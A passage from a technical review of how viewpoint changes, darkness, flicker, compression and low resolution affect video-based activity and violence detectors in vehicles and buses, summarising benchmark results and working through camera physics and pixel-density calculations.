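Filming each action with several cameras at once gives a cleaner test of viewpoint, because the people and their movements stay the same. Martin, Roitberg and colleagues (2019) did this for *Drive&Act*, using a converted Audi A3 in a driving simulator. Fifteen people carried out 34 activities, such as drinking, opening a laptop and fastening a seat belt, in front of five near-infrared cameras and one Kinect, which records colour, depth and infrared. Random guessing would identify the activity correctly 2.9% of the time. None of the activities is violent, but because the clips are short and the differences between activities small, the dataset is a useful test of how well networks recognise body movements from a new camera position.

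Martin and colleagues trained the 3D network I3D separately on footage from each camera. When tested on the same near-infrared camera it was trained on, its accuracy ranged from 50%, for a camera that showed little but the driver's face, to 70%, for one mounted high at the front. On a different near-infrared camera, its accuracy was between 4% and 13%.

A poor camera position therefore reduced performance by about 20 points at most, while an unfamiliar one reduced it by more than 40. Footage from the unfamiliar position still contained much of the information needed to recognise the activities, since a network trained on that camera could use it. A detector is therefore likely to work better in a new position if the operator can first train it on footage recorded there.

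The network trained on the Kinect's infrared video scored 73% on that video but only 27% on video from a near-infrared camera in roughly the same place. The sensor and framing had also changed, so viewpoint cannot explain the whole drop.

Newer networks do better on unfamiliar views but still lose most of their accuracy. In *T-MASK*, Ponbagavathi, Peng and Roitberg (2025) kept DINOv2, a large image network pre-trained on varied pictures, unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it, using video from the camera near the inner mirror.

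| Test camera | Distance from the training view | Accuracy | Accuracy with T-MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner mirror (training view) | – | 78.6% | 79.0% |
| Steering wheel | 1.26 | 31.0% | 32.2% |
| Pillar on the driver's side | 1.82 | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Pillar on the passenger's side | 1.86 | 24.7% | 26.0% |
| Ceiling | 3.28 | 17.3% | 19.5% |

The distance in the table combines how far the camera moved, t, with how far it turned, θ:

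distance = √(t² + θ²)

Accuracy falls steadily as this number grows, but this pattern comes from only four cameras. The formula also adds a length to an angle, so how much moving the camera counts relative to turning it depends on the units.

Common activities count for more in these percentages. The measure used in 2019 weights all activities equally. By that measure, the DINOv2 system scored 62% on the training view and 20% on unfamiliar views, where I3D had scored about 7%. Ponbagavathi and colleagues also fully retrained and tested a video network, Video Swin, which did no better than DINOv2 across views.

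T-MASK, the proposed remedy, compares each small patch of a frame with the same patch in the next and hides the patches that barely change. The idea is that a dashboard or seat carries more information about the camera's position than about the action. Accuracy across the unfamiliar views rose from 26.3% to 27.5%, a small gain compared with the loss of about 50 points. Hiding a similar share of patches at random lowered accuracy slightly, so the choice of patches mattered. On a moving bus, T-MASK would probably not hide the scenery in the windows, because it changes from frame to frame.

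### From a dashcam to a roadside camera

Moving the camera from inside a car to the roadside is a larger change of viewpoint. In *Observe Before You Alert*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) trained a vision-language model on dashcam video to warn drivers of accidents. Once a second, the system stays silent, keeps observing or raises an alert. Wang and colleagues tested it on 2,211 simulated collisions filmed from fixed roadside cameras. It raised an alert at some point before the impact in 88.9% of the clips, and within the last two seconds in 74.8%. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a general model not trained for this task, raised an alert in 2.1%.

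Wang and colleagues conclude that their system transfers well to the new viewpoint. But every clip contains a collision, so the test cannot measure false alarms, and a system that raised alerts constantly would score 100%.

Frequent alerts may explain much of the result. In the paper's clips, the system made an average of about eight one-second decisions before the impact, and its first alert came an average of 7.3 seconds before it, so in many clips it must have raised an alert almost as soon as the video began.

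It also raised many false alerts on dashcam video. Only 18.8% of the seconds in which it raised an alert called for one. Together with the paper's other accuracy figures, this implies alerts in about 40% of the seconds that did not call for one. If the system raised alerts at random at that rate, the chance of at least one alert in eight decisions would be

1 − 0.6⁸ = 98%

Neighbouring seconds resemble each other and the system filters its alerts, so the real figure for uneventful roadside video would be lower. Still, 88.9% is weak evidence that the model recognised danger from the roadside. Testing it on a few hundred roadside clips without a collision would show whether it recognised danger.

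### Training on several views

The most direct remedy is to train on video from more camera positions. *Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System* (Bhalla, Hellert and Kasneci, November 2025) combined this with a change of sensor from near-infrared to colour, again using the Drive&Act recordings.

Their method has two stages. The first uses near-infrared clips of the same activity from three cameras and trains the network to give them similar internal descriptions. For a clip *i* and a matching clip *j*, it minimises

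loss = −log [ exp(s(i, j) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(s(i, k) ÷ τ) ]

Here s measures how similar two descriptions are, τ is a constant, and the sum covers all other clips *k* in the batch. The loss is small when the clip is much more similar to its match than to the others. The second stage uses unlabelled colour video from the first camera and aligns its descriptions with those of the near-infrared video.

The table gives accuracies for MViT, the better of the two networks they tried.

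| Training | First camera | Second camera | Third camera | Back camera (never in training) | First position, in colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First camera only | 89.0% | 22.3% | 34.6% | 21.7% | 42.0% |
| Three cameras | 90.0% | 84.2% | 80.9% | 38.6% | 37.1% |
| First camera, then colour | 90.0% | 21.2% | 35.2% | 21.6% | 88.7% |
| Three cameras, then colour | 89.4% | 84.9% | 85.2% | 38.9% | 89.3% |

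Training on footage from three cameras nearly solved the problem for those cameras. It also improved accuracy on the back camera, but only to below 40%. The three training cameras all filmed from above and in front of the driver, so the network was poorly prepared for a view from behind. A developer who knows where the cameras will go should therefore collect footage from each position, since footage from other positions is only a partial substitute.

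The two stages solved largely separate problems. Bhalla and colleagues report a gain of almost 50% on colour video over a network that had never received colour video. But the full method gained only 0.6 points over the network that had adapted to colour after training on one camera.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with ordinary training on all three cameras, so the extra footage may explain more of the improvement than the special loss function does. On a separate driver-monitoring dataset filmed from above, the full method reached 24.9%, compared with 9.9% for the network trained on one camera. Most of the drop in performance returned when the dataset changed as well as the camera.

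The method needs synchronised video from several cameras. A developer can record that in one test vehicle, but public violence datasets consist mostly of separate single-camera clips.

### Body keypoints in 3D

A punch covers 0.6 m in space wherever the camera is, so a detector that uses the 3D positions of joints should depend less on viewpoint. If two or more cameras record the same wrist, each gives a line along which the wrist must lie, and the software calculates where the lines meet. With one ordinary camera, the software has to estimate depth from the picture.

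Even after the software recovers depth, poses measured relative to the camera differ in rotation and scale when the camera moves, as *V-VIPE* points out. The software has to convert them to a common frame of reference, for instance by turning every body to face the same way.

Martin, Lerch and Voit (2023), in *Viewpoint Invariant 3D Driver Body Pose-Based Activity Recognition*, compared recognition from 3D body poses with ordinary video networks. When the camera position changed, performance fell by 90% for the video networks and by 83% for 3D poses. Adding altered copies of the training examples (augmentation) limited the drop for 3D poses to 35%. The small advantage without augmentation suggests that 3D coordinates alone do not make a detector independent of the camera, perhaps because errors in the estimated joint positions also change with the view.

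On the camera used for training, video networks were still more accurate than pose methods. In the 2019 Drive&Act test, I3D reached 64% and the best pose method 47%. If the percentages reported in 2023 are relative drops, applying them to these starting points would leave about 6% for video and 31% for poses. The DINOv2 system scored 20% in 2025, which suggests that video networks have since narrowed the gap. 3D poses could still be the better choice for a detector that has to work in many vehicle models, despite some loss of accuracy on the original view, provided the cameras show enough of each body.

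Cameras that directly measure depth cost more. Fraunhofer IOSB cites average 2024 prices in China of about $36 for an ordinary near-infrared camera module and $42 for one with two lenses or a depth sensor.

### Several cameras in one cabin

Using more cameras makes it less likely that a seat or a bad angle hides a whole attack. The simplest arrangement runs the detector on every camera and raises an alarm if any score exceeds the threshold. This reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. If each of four cameras had a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

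Averaging the scores from each video source is a more cautious approach. On Drive&Act, Martin and colleagues used it to raise accuracy from 65% with the best single source to 69% with all of them. Each network had trained on its own view, so the gain shows the value of extra information but does not apply to camera positions absent from training.

The 2026 recordings by Gorelik and colleagues show how much a single camera can miss in a bus. They put four cameras in a stationary city bus and filmed scenes with one or two occupants. YOLO26x, a current person detector, missed 18.8% of people on the front-left camera, 24.3% on the back-right, 31.2% on the front-right and 60.7% on the centre-left. These figures include people who were outside the camera's field of view.

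If the four cameras missed people independently, all four would miss the same person less than 1% of the time. But someone crouching behind a seat may be hidden from several cameras at once, so the real rate is probably higher. The recordings cannot show how much higher, because Gorelik and colleagues used the same four cameras to list the occupants.

Combining the views is hardest when people are close together. The estimated 3D positions of one person differed by up to about 1 m between cameras, which is more than the distance between two people in a fight. Software that merges nearby estimates could therefore treat an attacker and victim as one person. Gorelik and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing each merged person to include only one detection per camera. A visual check still found 48 cases where the software had grouped a pose wrongly, even though there were never more than two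 people on board.

Networks trained on the combined views can locate people well in the bus where they were trained. The best one reached an average precision of 0.96 with a tolerance of 0.5 m and 0.73 with a tolerance of 0.2 m, on a scale where 1 means no missed or false detections. The dataset also has labels for punching, pushing and mugging, but Gorelik and colleagues have not yet trained a network to recognise them, so no one has used these recordings to test whether four cameras detect a fight on a bus better than one well-placed camera.

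## Darkness and changing light

Darkness can remove detail that would still be in the picture after a change of camera position. A network can usually learn to work from a new position because most of the detail remains. Darkness also changes how the camera operates. A bus camera uses different exposure, amplification and filtering at night than at noon, and each alters how a punch looks on video.

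### What a camera does as light falls

During each exposure, every pixel of the sensor counts particles of light, called photons. They arrive at random, so the count varies even when nothing in the scene changes. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the standard deviation of the count is √N:

signal-to-noise ratio = N ÷ √N = √N

A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. With a hundredth of the light, it collects 100 photons and the ratio falls to 10.

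The camera's electronics add further noise. Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, simulate three kinds on top of the photon noise. Read noise comes from the circuits that measure each pixel, row noise shifts whole lines of the picture and shows up as bands, and rounding adds a small error. If the read noise has a standard deviation of r photons, then

signal-to-noise ratio = N ÷ √(N + r²)

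With r = 10, the signal-to-noise ratio hardly changes at 10,000 photons, but at 100 photons it falls from 10 to 7. At 10 photons it falls from 3.2 to 0.95, so the noise is larger than the signal. In the dark, the camera raises its gain, which brightens the picture but multiplies most of the noise along with the signal, so the ratio hardly improves.

Methods that subtract one frame from the next are especially sensitive to this noise. Suppose a sleeve sends 120 photons to each pixel and the seat behind it sends 100. When the sleeve moves across the seat, the pixel changes by 20 photons, while the noise in the difference is √220, or about 15. With a hundred times as much light, the change would be 2,000 and the noise only about 148. Shrinking the frame helps if the software averages neighbouring pixels. Going from 1280 by 720 to 224 by 224 combines about 18 pixels into one, which improves the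 ratio of change to noise about fourfold but loses fine detail.

The camera can also collect more light by exposing each frame for longer, but then a moving fist blurs. At 5 m/s:

blur at 1/30 s = 5 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.17 m

blur at 1/500 s = 5 ÷ 500 = 0.01 m

In the earlier example of a punch thrown across the view 3 m from the camera, the longer exposure smears the punch across about 56 pixels instead of 3. But it also collects about 17 times as much light, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio about fourfold. At 30 frames per second, the exposure cannot exceed 1/30 s, so some cameras lower the frame rate in the dark to allow longer exposures. At 10 frames per second, a 0.6 m punch at this speed lasts little more than one frame.

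Motion blur doesn't always prevent detection, because a network trained on night footage could learn to treat a streak as a sign of fast movement. A pose estimator has a harder task because it has to place the wrist somewhere along a smear longer than the fist.

Most cameras then apply noise reduction, often by averaging each pixel over several frames. Averaging four frames doubles the signal-to-noise ratio of everything that stays still, but a moving fist becomes four copies, each with a quarter of its original contrast. Better filters stop averaging where they detect movement, but in a noisy picture they can mistake movement for noise. The video may then look clean to a guard because the seats and seated passengers are sharp, even though most of the punch is no longer visible.

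### Glare, tunnels and flicker

Too much light also removes detail, because a pixel can record only so many photons before it turns white. Headlights or a low sun behind a passenger can turn the window white and leave the passenger as a dark outline. No later processing can recover detail from the white area. A dirty camera cover also scatters light, which lowers the contrast in the rest of the image.

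Automatic exposure corrects for changes in brightness, but it lags because it works from frames the camera has already taken. If the light falls 200-fold as a bus enters a tunnel, and the camera can double its combined exposure and gain every five frames, it needs log₂(200), or 7.6, doublings. These take 38 frames, or about 1.3 seconds at 30 frames per second, so a one-second clip from the tunnel entrance could be mostly black. At the exit, the same lag produces white frames. But if the camera responded faster, it would react to every passing lamp and the whole picture would pulse.

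Street lamps also create moving patterns inside the vehicle. A bus travelling at 36 km/h passes a lamp every three seconds if the lamps are 30 m apart, and each one sweeps a patch of light across the seats and passengers. Frame differences and optical flow register the patch's edge, formed by the shadow of the window frame, as motion. Training footage with such changes has been scarce. *NADS-Net* (2019), which describes a system for locating drivers' joints and seat belts, reports that public pose datasets were unsuitable because the system needed night infrared images and images of people in light that changes as they drive. Its developers instead recorded 100 people in a Volvo over seven months.

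Flicker can look like motion even when nothing in the scene moves. The brightness of a pixel depends on the light falling on a surface, L, and the share of it that the surface reflects, R. If the surface stays still, the difference between two frames is

difference = R × [L(t) − L(t−1)]

When the light changes, the difference between frames is not zero, even where nothing moves. Pale surfaces change most, so the outlines of motionless seats and people appear in the difference image.

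Many lamps on a 50 Hz mains supply flicker 100 times a second. A camera running at 30 frames per second takes a frame every 3⅓ flickers, so it records the lamp at a different point in the flicker each time, and the video brightens and dims ten times a second. At 25 frames per second, exactly four flickers fit between frames and the effect disappears. An exposure of 1/100 s also removes it, because each frame then covers a whole flicker. A shorter exposure, such as 1/500 s, reduces the blur on a moving fist but makes the flicker worse.

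Many sensors record the rows of a frame one after another, which turns flicker into light and dark bands that drift up or down the picture. Dividing each frame by its average brightness before subtracting removes flicker that affects the whole picture equally, but not drifting bands or the effect of one faulty lamp.

### Near-infrared cabin lighting

People can't see near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, but ordinary silicon sensors can detect it. Near-infrared LEDs beside the camera can therefore light a cabin at night without disturbing anyone. The camera can then use a short exposure and little gain, which reduces both blur and noise. Near-infrared cameras need their own precise calibration, according to *In-Cabin Testing*, a web page by Image Engineering, which sells camera test equipment.

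Light from the LEDs weakens with the square of the distance, so a passenger 4 m away receives one-sixteenth as much as a passenger 1 m away. This difference matters little in a car, but in a long bus the nearest seat may be overexposed while the back row stays dark. Windows, mirrors and screens can also reflect the LEDs into the lens.

Near-infrared video has no colour, and familiar contrasts change. Many dyes that look black or dark blue reflect near-infrared strongly, so a dark jacket can appear pale grey. Different skin tones look more alike. The edge between an arm and a shirt can fade, or the lighter of the two can become the darker.

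A network trained on colour video has filters that respond to differences between the red, green and blue channels. Software usually feeds it near-infrared video by copying the same grey image into all three channels. The channels are then identical, so those filters contribute nothing useful.

A change of sensor can greatly reduce accuracy even without darkness. When Bhalla and colleagues tested two networks on the Drive&Act recordings, switching from near-infrared to colour at the same viewpoint more than halved the accuracy of both until they adapted to unlabelled colour video. A detector trained on public violence footage would usually have to switch from colour to near-infrared, and the loss in that direction could differ.

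### Day, night and a different car

The largest day-to-night test inside vehicles concerns distracted driving, not violence. *100-Driver* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) recorded 100 drivers in five vehicles with four cameras, producing 470,208 still images of normal driving and 21 distractions, such as yawning and operating the navigation system. All daytime images are in colour and all night images are near-infrared, so time of day and image type always change together.

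ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 77.3% accuracy when trained and tested on daytime images from the side camera, and 74.1% when trained and tested on night images. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the gap to poor lighting, but only 17 drivers took part in both sessions and the mix of cars differed, so the change in drivers and cars could also explain a three-point gap. Near-infrared images evidently contain most of the information a network needs, provided it is trained on them.

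Accuracy was far lower when the network was trained on one condition and tested on another. *Enhancing Cross-Dataset Performance of Distracted Driving Detection With Score Softmax Classifier* (2023) compares the original accuracies with those of a modified version. The table shows results for ResNet-50 trained on daytime images from the side camera. Random guessing among 22 classes would give 4.5% accuracy.

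| Change between training and testing | Original accuracy | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 80.5% |
| Day in colour to night in near-infrared | 33.4% | 60.1% |
| Side camera to one of the three front cameras | 4.1–15.0% | 3.5–17.3% |
| Mazda to Lynk&Co, both by day | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| Saloon cars to SUVs, by day | 42.3% | 72.3% |
| Saloon cars to a van, by day | 8.0% | 73.7% |

The original network's accuracy on the side camera fell by about 44 points from day to night. On the three front cameras, its accuracy at night was only 12.5% to 19.2%. But accuracy was almost as low after changing from a Mazda to a Lynk&Co in daylight (34.0%) as after changing from day to night (33.4%). Most of the Mazda images were taken by day and most of the Lynk&Co images at night, so part of the apparent loss from darkness may have come from the change of car.

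The modified version trains the network to give less rigid scores, so that it relies less on the background. Its developers say that shiny surfaces, such as the central screen, mislead ordinary networks at night. Their explanation fits the gains across vehicles, but they also altered the colours, blur and perspective of the training images much more than Wang, Li and colleagues had. Colour changes alone could make a network less dependent on colour, so the new scoring method may account for only part of the gains.

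Wang, Li and colleagues also tried domain adaptation, adding unlabelled night images to the labelled daytime ones. Their best methods performed nearly as well as a network trained on labelled night images, and sometimes better. They used still images, so their results don't show how blur and noise affect a detector that relies on movement.

### Recognising actions in dark video

*Going Deeper into Recognizing Actions in Dark Environments* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes ARID, a video dataset of 3,784 clips in which 11 volunteers perform 11 actions, such as running, drinking and pushing, in poorly lit places indoors and outdoors. Four networks trained on this footage reached between 60% and 76% accuracy. All four did better on actions that involve an object than on actions such as walking and turning. Xu and colleagues point out that a cup can help identify drinking, while telling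 running from walking depends on movement. A fistfight also has no object to identify it, so it may be among the harder actions to recognise.

For a public competition in 2021, the organisers trained three networks on 643 normally lit clips of five actions, including pushing, and tested them on 722 dark clips. Accuracy was 24% to 27%, compared with about 20% for guessing. When trained on labelled dark clips, the same designs reached 46%, 75% and 77%, so the dark clips contained usable information that the first networks had not learned to use. However, the normally lit clips came from another dataset with different people and scenes, so darkness was not the only difference.

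In the competition's other test, which had six actions, a network called SlowOnly scored 27% with colour frames and 57% to 60% with optical flow. This is surprising because noise should harm flow, and it suggests that coarse movement can remain detectable when appearance is almost lost. Another network, I3D, scored about 20% to 23% and did no better with flow than with colour. Several leading teams also used flow, but they had no clear advantage over those that did not.

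Accuracy on ARID has since risen close to the maximum. *OwlSight* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.3% on ARID and 94.9% on ARID1.5, an enlarged version with 5,572 clips from 24 scenes. Much of the progress came from better general-purpose networks. On ARID1.5, SlowFast reached 67% and the newer MViTv2 reached 88%, both without any special treatment of darkness.

These figures apply to networks trained on dark video from the same collection. The original dataset had only 11 volunteers, so many of the same people probably appear in both training and test clips. A detector trained on daylight fights and installed on a night bus is closer to the 24% to 27% result, although a 2026 network might do considerably better.

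### Whether brightening the picture helps

The obvious remedy is to brighten the video before the network processes it. A common method, gamma correction, raises each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power:

output = input^γ, where γ = log(target average) ÷ log(current average)

For a dark frame with an average brightness of 0.05 and a target of 0.5, the exponent γ is 0.23. A pixel at 0.01 becomes 0.34 and one at 0.02 becomes 0.40. The difference between them grows sixfold, whether it comes from the edge of a sleeve or from noise. Brightening can bring the frame into the brightness range a network was trained on, but it cannot add information the camera did not record.

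Xu and colleagues tested four ready-made brightening methods on six networks in the competition's six-action test, where guessing would be about 17% accurate. Two of their tables give different accuracies for three of the networks without brightening, so both values appear here.

| Network | No brightening | Gamma | LIME | Zero-DCE | StableLLVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 21.6% | 19.1% | 18.4% | 18.4% | 19.9% |
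| 3D-ResNet-50 | 26.4% or 34.1% | 39.5% | 39.0% | 48.8% | 46.2% |
| 3D-ResNeXt-101 | 34.1% or 34.5% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 60.3% | 34.5% |
| TSM | 34.5% or 26.4% | 26.8% | 27.5% | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| SlowOnly | 27.1% | 37.5% | 27.5% | 27.6% | 30.4% |
| X3D-M | 20.3% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 19.1% | 17.8% |

Zero-DCE, which uses a neural network to choose a brightness curve for each pixel, nearly doubled 3D-ResNeXt-101's accuracy but barely changed SlowOnly's. Xu and colleagues conclude that brightening does not help consistently and can do harm by adding noise and artefacts. The evidence of harm is weaker than it looks. I3D and X3D-M lost two or three points, but they were barely better than guessing before brightening. TSM lost nearly eight points on average if its starting accuracy was 34.5%, but gained slightly if it was 26.4%.

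Both top teams in the competition brightened their video. The winners used gamma correction and reached 93.7% accuracy, and the runners-up used Zero-DCE and reached 92.3%. Both teams also changed the networks and the training, so it is unclear how much of their accuracy came from brightening. The winners, for example, trained for up to 800 passes through the data, compared with 30 for Xu and colleagues.

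OwlSight provides a closer comparison because it tests the system with one part removed at a time. Without the module that adjusts brightness, accuracy on ARID1.5 fell from 94.9% to 92.4%. Keeping the module but setting its target average brightness to 0.3 instead of 0.5 reduced accuracy to 90.3%.

Brightening each frame separately can cause flicker, because the settings may vary slightly from frame to frame. OwlSight's training therefore penalises the network when frame-to-frame differences in the brightened video depart from those in the dark original. Removing this penalty lowered accuracy to 92.0%. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues conclude that brightening helps only if it keeps these differences stable. The competition winners' success is consistent with that conclusion, since they applied the same gamma curve to every frame.

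Another approach uses brightened video only to guide training. In *DL-KDD* (2024), a "teacher" network receives frames brightened by Zero-DCE, and a "student" network learns from the teacher. DL-KDD scored 97.3% on ARID in the OwlSight comparison. *Seeing in the Dark* (2025) also proposes a teacher-student design for dark video.

Brightening has been less reliable for vision-language models, which usually run without training on the operator's footage. Park and colleagues used software to darken indoor pictures by factors of 4 to 512 and asked models about rooms and objects. Every model did worse as the light fell. Four brightening methods helped at some darkness levels but not others, and none restored accuracy to its level on well-lit pictures. One reason is that rounding merges different shades when a picture is darkened, and no brightening method can recover them. At the darkest level,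 pure white falls from a pixel value of 255 to about 15, leaving only 16 brightness values for the whole picture.

Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SynDORBench*, address the related problem of how to mark a model's answer when even a person could not see anyone in the picture. They collected human judgements on 2,000 computer-generated images and used them to label the night images by whether a person would be visible. These labels separate the model's mistakes from failures of the camera. However, the main results average over all times of day, so they do not isolate the effect of darkness.

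Brightening methods can fail on unfamiliar footage. *3L-D* (2026) presents scale-model outdoor scenes recorded at five levels of night. Current methods struggled on these scenes, and the paper warns that results on easier tests may not carry over. *PiLLVD* (2026) tests ready-made methods on real moving scenes, but it measures how closely the output matches a well-lit picture and how stable it is between frames. A method could do well on both measures without helping a detector find a fight.

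### Violence at night

Very few tests measure violence detection in the dark. The clearest is an old one, from *Low-light Environment Neural Surveillance* (2020). Potter, Gridley and colleagues staged thefts, assaults and shootings in what they call near pitch-black conditions, and added clips with no crime. Their dataset, LENS-4, contains 3,660 clips of three to four seconds. They chose a sensitive visible-light camera over an infrared one, partly because, they said, infrared cameras need a heat signature to distinguish objects. This is true of thermal cameras but not of near-infrared ones, which record reflected light.

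The system combined one network for colour frames with another for optical flow. On the test clips, the colour network reached 65.5% accuracy, the flow network about 70% and the combination 71.5%. Guessing among the four classes would give roughly 25%. As in the SlowOnly result, movement was at least as useful as appearance.

It is hard to tell from the 71.5% figure how reliably the system would raise alarms. The colour network often confused assault with theft, which lowers its accuracy but would still alert a guard if the system raised an alarm for any crime. The flow network scored 87% on the clips used to tune it and 70% on the test clips, which suggests that it had partly learned particular people or scenes. Potter and colleagues call the number and variety of actors "extremely small".

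LENS-4 also has no matching daylight footage, so it cannot be used to measure how much darkness reduced accuracy. Bus Violence, by contrast, has fights filmed only by day. Lighting also caused failures in a French field trial of video analysis software, but a field trial cannot hold all other conditions constant.

In the missing experiment, actors would repeat the same fights in the same bus by day, at night under cabin lights, and at night under near-infrared, with the camera's automatic settings left on. Darkening daylight clips in software would be cheaper, but just dimming them and adding noise would not reproduce the motion blur from longer exposures or the smearing from noise reduction, which may obscure a fast punch the most.

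## Low resolution, distance and compression

Distance reduces detail even in good light. A person at the far end of a platform covers few pixels, and compression and resizing then discard some of the remaining detail. "Resolution" can refer to several quantities, and improving one often does not improve the others.

| Quantity | Meaning | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor resolution | Number of pixels in the camera's picture | Camera |
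| Pixel density | Number of pixels that cover one metre where the person stands | Sensor, viewing angle and distance |
| Lens sharpness | How little the lens spreads the light from a single point | Optics, focus and dirt |
| Network input size | Number of pixels in the frame the network receives | Software |
| Compression | How much detail the encoder discards | Bit rate |
| Frame rate | Number of pictures per second | Camera, then the software's sampling |

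### How many pixels a person covers

Take a camera that records 1920 by 1080 pixels with a horizontal view of 90 degrees, and a person standing 10 m away:

width of the view = 2 × 10 × tan(45°) = 20 m

pixel density = 1920 ÷ 20 = 96 pixels per metre

At 10 m from a camera that captures 96 pixels per metre at that distance, a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide covers about 163 by 48 pixels. At 20 m, the density halves to 48 pixels per metre. Poor focus also reduces detail. If the lens spreads each point of light over three pixels, the picture at 10 m shows little more detail than a sharp one with 32 pixels per metre.

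The software then shrinks the frame to 224 by 224 pixels:

height = 163 × 224 ÷ 1080 ≈ 34 pixels

width = 48 × 224 ÷ 1920 ≈ 6 pixels

After the software shrinks the frame, a fist is about one pixel wide and the person covers 34 by 6 pixels. A 3840 by 2160 camera would double the original pixel density to 192 pixels per metre, but the person would be the same size after shrinking. A higher-resolution camera may therefore make no difference unless the software also takes larger inputs or crops the frame around people.

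An input of 336 by 336 pixels would raise the person's size to 51 by 8 pixels, but the model would have to process 2.25 times as many pixels. Cropping makes people larger still. A square 3 m wide around two people is 288 pixels wide in the original frame, and shrinking it to 224 leaves each person about 127 by 37 pixels. At 10 m, the 3840-pixel camera adds nothing, because its crop shrinks to the same 224 pixels. It helps beyond about 13 m, where the 1920-pixel camera can no longer fill a 224-pixel crop with real detail. The 3840-pixel camera can do so up to about 26 m.

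Shrinking the frames also removes much of the difference in resolution between old and new footage. *GTA-Crime* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) lists the resolution of UCF-Crime as 320 by 240 pixels. With the same 90-degree view, a person at 10 m would cover 27 by 8 pixels in such a video and 25 by 6 after resizing, close to the 34 by 6 in resized footage from the modern camera. Differences in compression and lens quality remain.

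### Pixel densities in the surveillance standard

Installers plan cameras with the help of IEC 62676-4, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Four widely used levels of pixel density come from its 2014 edition, and *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2014* (2026), a guide from the Swedish camera maker Axis, lists them. Detecting that someone is present requires 25 pixels per metre, observing details such as distinctive clothing about 63, recognising someone the viewer has seen before 125, and identifying a person 250.

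The second edition, IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), replaced those levels with seven new ones in October 2025. The table lists the description of each new level from Axis' *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025) and the greatest distance at which the 1920-pixel camera above would reach that level.

| Level | Pixels per metre | What a viewer can determine | Greatest distance |
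|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | Whether an object is moving | 48 m |
| Outline | 40 | Which way it is moving | 24 m |
| Discern | 80 | Whether it is a person, vehicle or animal | 12 m |
| Perceive | 125 | Movements, but no personal characteristics | 7.7 m |
| Characterize | 250 | Type of person, gait and behaviour | 3.8 m |
| Validate | 500 | Whether it is a known person, and what they did | 1.9 m |
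| Scrutinize | 1,500 | Identity with high certainty | 0.6 m |

The revised IEC 62676-4 standard classes 250 pixels per metre as enough only to characterise a person, although the old edition classed it as enough to identify one. In Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* (2025), Michael Meissner, who led the revision, explains that the old level was based on a person filling the full height of an analogue television picture. It was also meant to allow identification "beyond reasonable doubt", which forensic experts consider impossible from video. The built-in levels in Axis's planning tool still followed the old edition in April 2026, so buyers need to check which edition a product uses.

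Axis stresses that the levels apply to people looking at a screen and that software needs other definitions. Meissner writes that 20 pixels per metre is enough for many systems to raise an alarm when something moves, and that 500 is enough for most face recognition software. Neither figure applies to violence detection, since noticing movement is much easier than telling a fight from a hug.

The levels also describe the recorded picture, but the network receives a smaller version. After shrinking, the person at 10 m has about 11 pixels per metre horizontally and 20 vertically. A human viewer would need 250 pixels per metre to judge behaviour. Detectors can still classify many clips from such frames, so the standard is a poor guide to the resolution they need.

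### Recognising actions in small pictures

In *TinyVIRAT*, Demir, Rawat and Shah (2020) measured how accuracy changes as video resolution falls. They tested the 3D network I3D on HMDB-51 and UCF-101, two collections of short clips of everyday and sporting actions. They enlarged the shrunken clips either by ordinary enlargement, which only smooths between existing pixels, or by super-resolution, which uses a network trained on pairs of sharp and shrunken video to add plausible detail.

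| Picture size | Enlargement | Accuracy on HMDB-51 | Accuracy on UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | None | 52.6% | 84.7% |
| 28 × 28 | Ordinary | 47.0% | 66.7% |
| 28 × 28 | Super-resolution | 56.0% | 82.9% |
| 14 × 14 | Ordinary | 10.6% | 14.1% |
| 14 × 14 | Super-resolution | 41.6% | 70.6% |

With ordinary enlargement, accuracy fell moderately at 28 by 28 pixels and sharply at 14 by 14. Super-resolution recovered most of the loss, but probably not by restoring the original detail. On HMDB-51, accuracy was even higher on the 28-pixel clips than on the sharp ones, which recovered detail alone cannot explain. Much of the benefit may come from training the system on poor video. An earlier network trained on sharp and tiny clips together reached 39.2% on HMDB-51 at 16 by 12 pixels, close to the 41.6% with super-resolution.

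Shrunken clips also lack the grain and sensor noise of real distant footage. Demir and colleagues therefore cut 12,829 clips, averaging 70 by 70 pixels, from surveillance video. A clip can contain several of 26 actions, so they measured F1, which combines the share of actions the network finds with the share of its answers that are right. I3D scored 28.7 out of 100, and 34.5 with super-resolution and a module that focuses on the people. The gain is much smaller than at 14 by 14 pixels, perhaps because these clips are larger, which left less detail to recover.

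Higher resolution appears to help mainly when the relevant visual details are small. In *F³Set* (2025), which tests the recognition of fast, fine-grained events, raising the input from 224 to 336 pixels increased F1 from 40.3 to 43.2. *HiResNets* (2026) tested object detection in video from head-worn cameras at resolutions up to full HD. Accuracy rose by about 10% on a dataset with many small objects but hardly at all on one with large objects. Intermediate resolutions generally worked best.

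Small inputs can be enough to detect large movements. *Seeing Seizures* (2026), which detects seizures in laboratory rodents, reports an F1 of 0.970 with 112-pixel inputs and 0.967 with 224-pixel inputs. The paper attributes the lack of improvement partly to seizures involving the whole body, which fits better than its other explanation, that low-resolution video was enlarged. The original footage was 300 to 480 pixels across, so a 224-pixel input should not need enlarging.

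A brawl also involves whole bodies, so a detector may still recognise it at low resolution. A slap, a snatched phone or a knife is more like the small objects and brief events that are easier to detect with more pixels. A detector could therefore keep a high overall accuracy on a set of fights while missing most of the smaller incidents.

### Cropping to people

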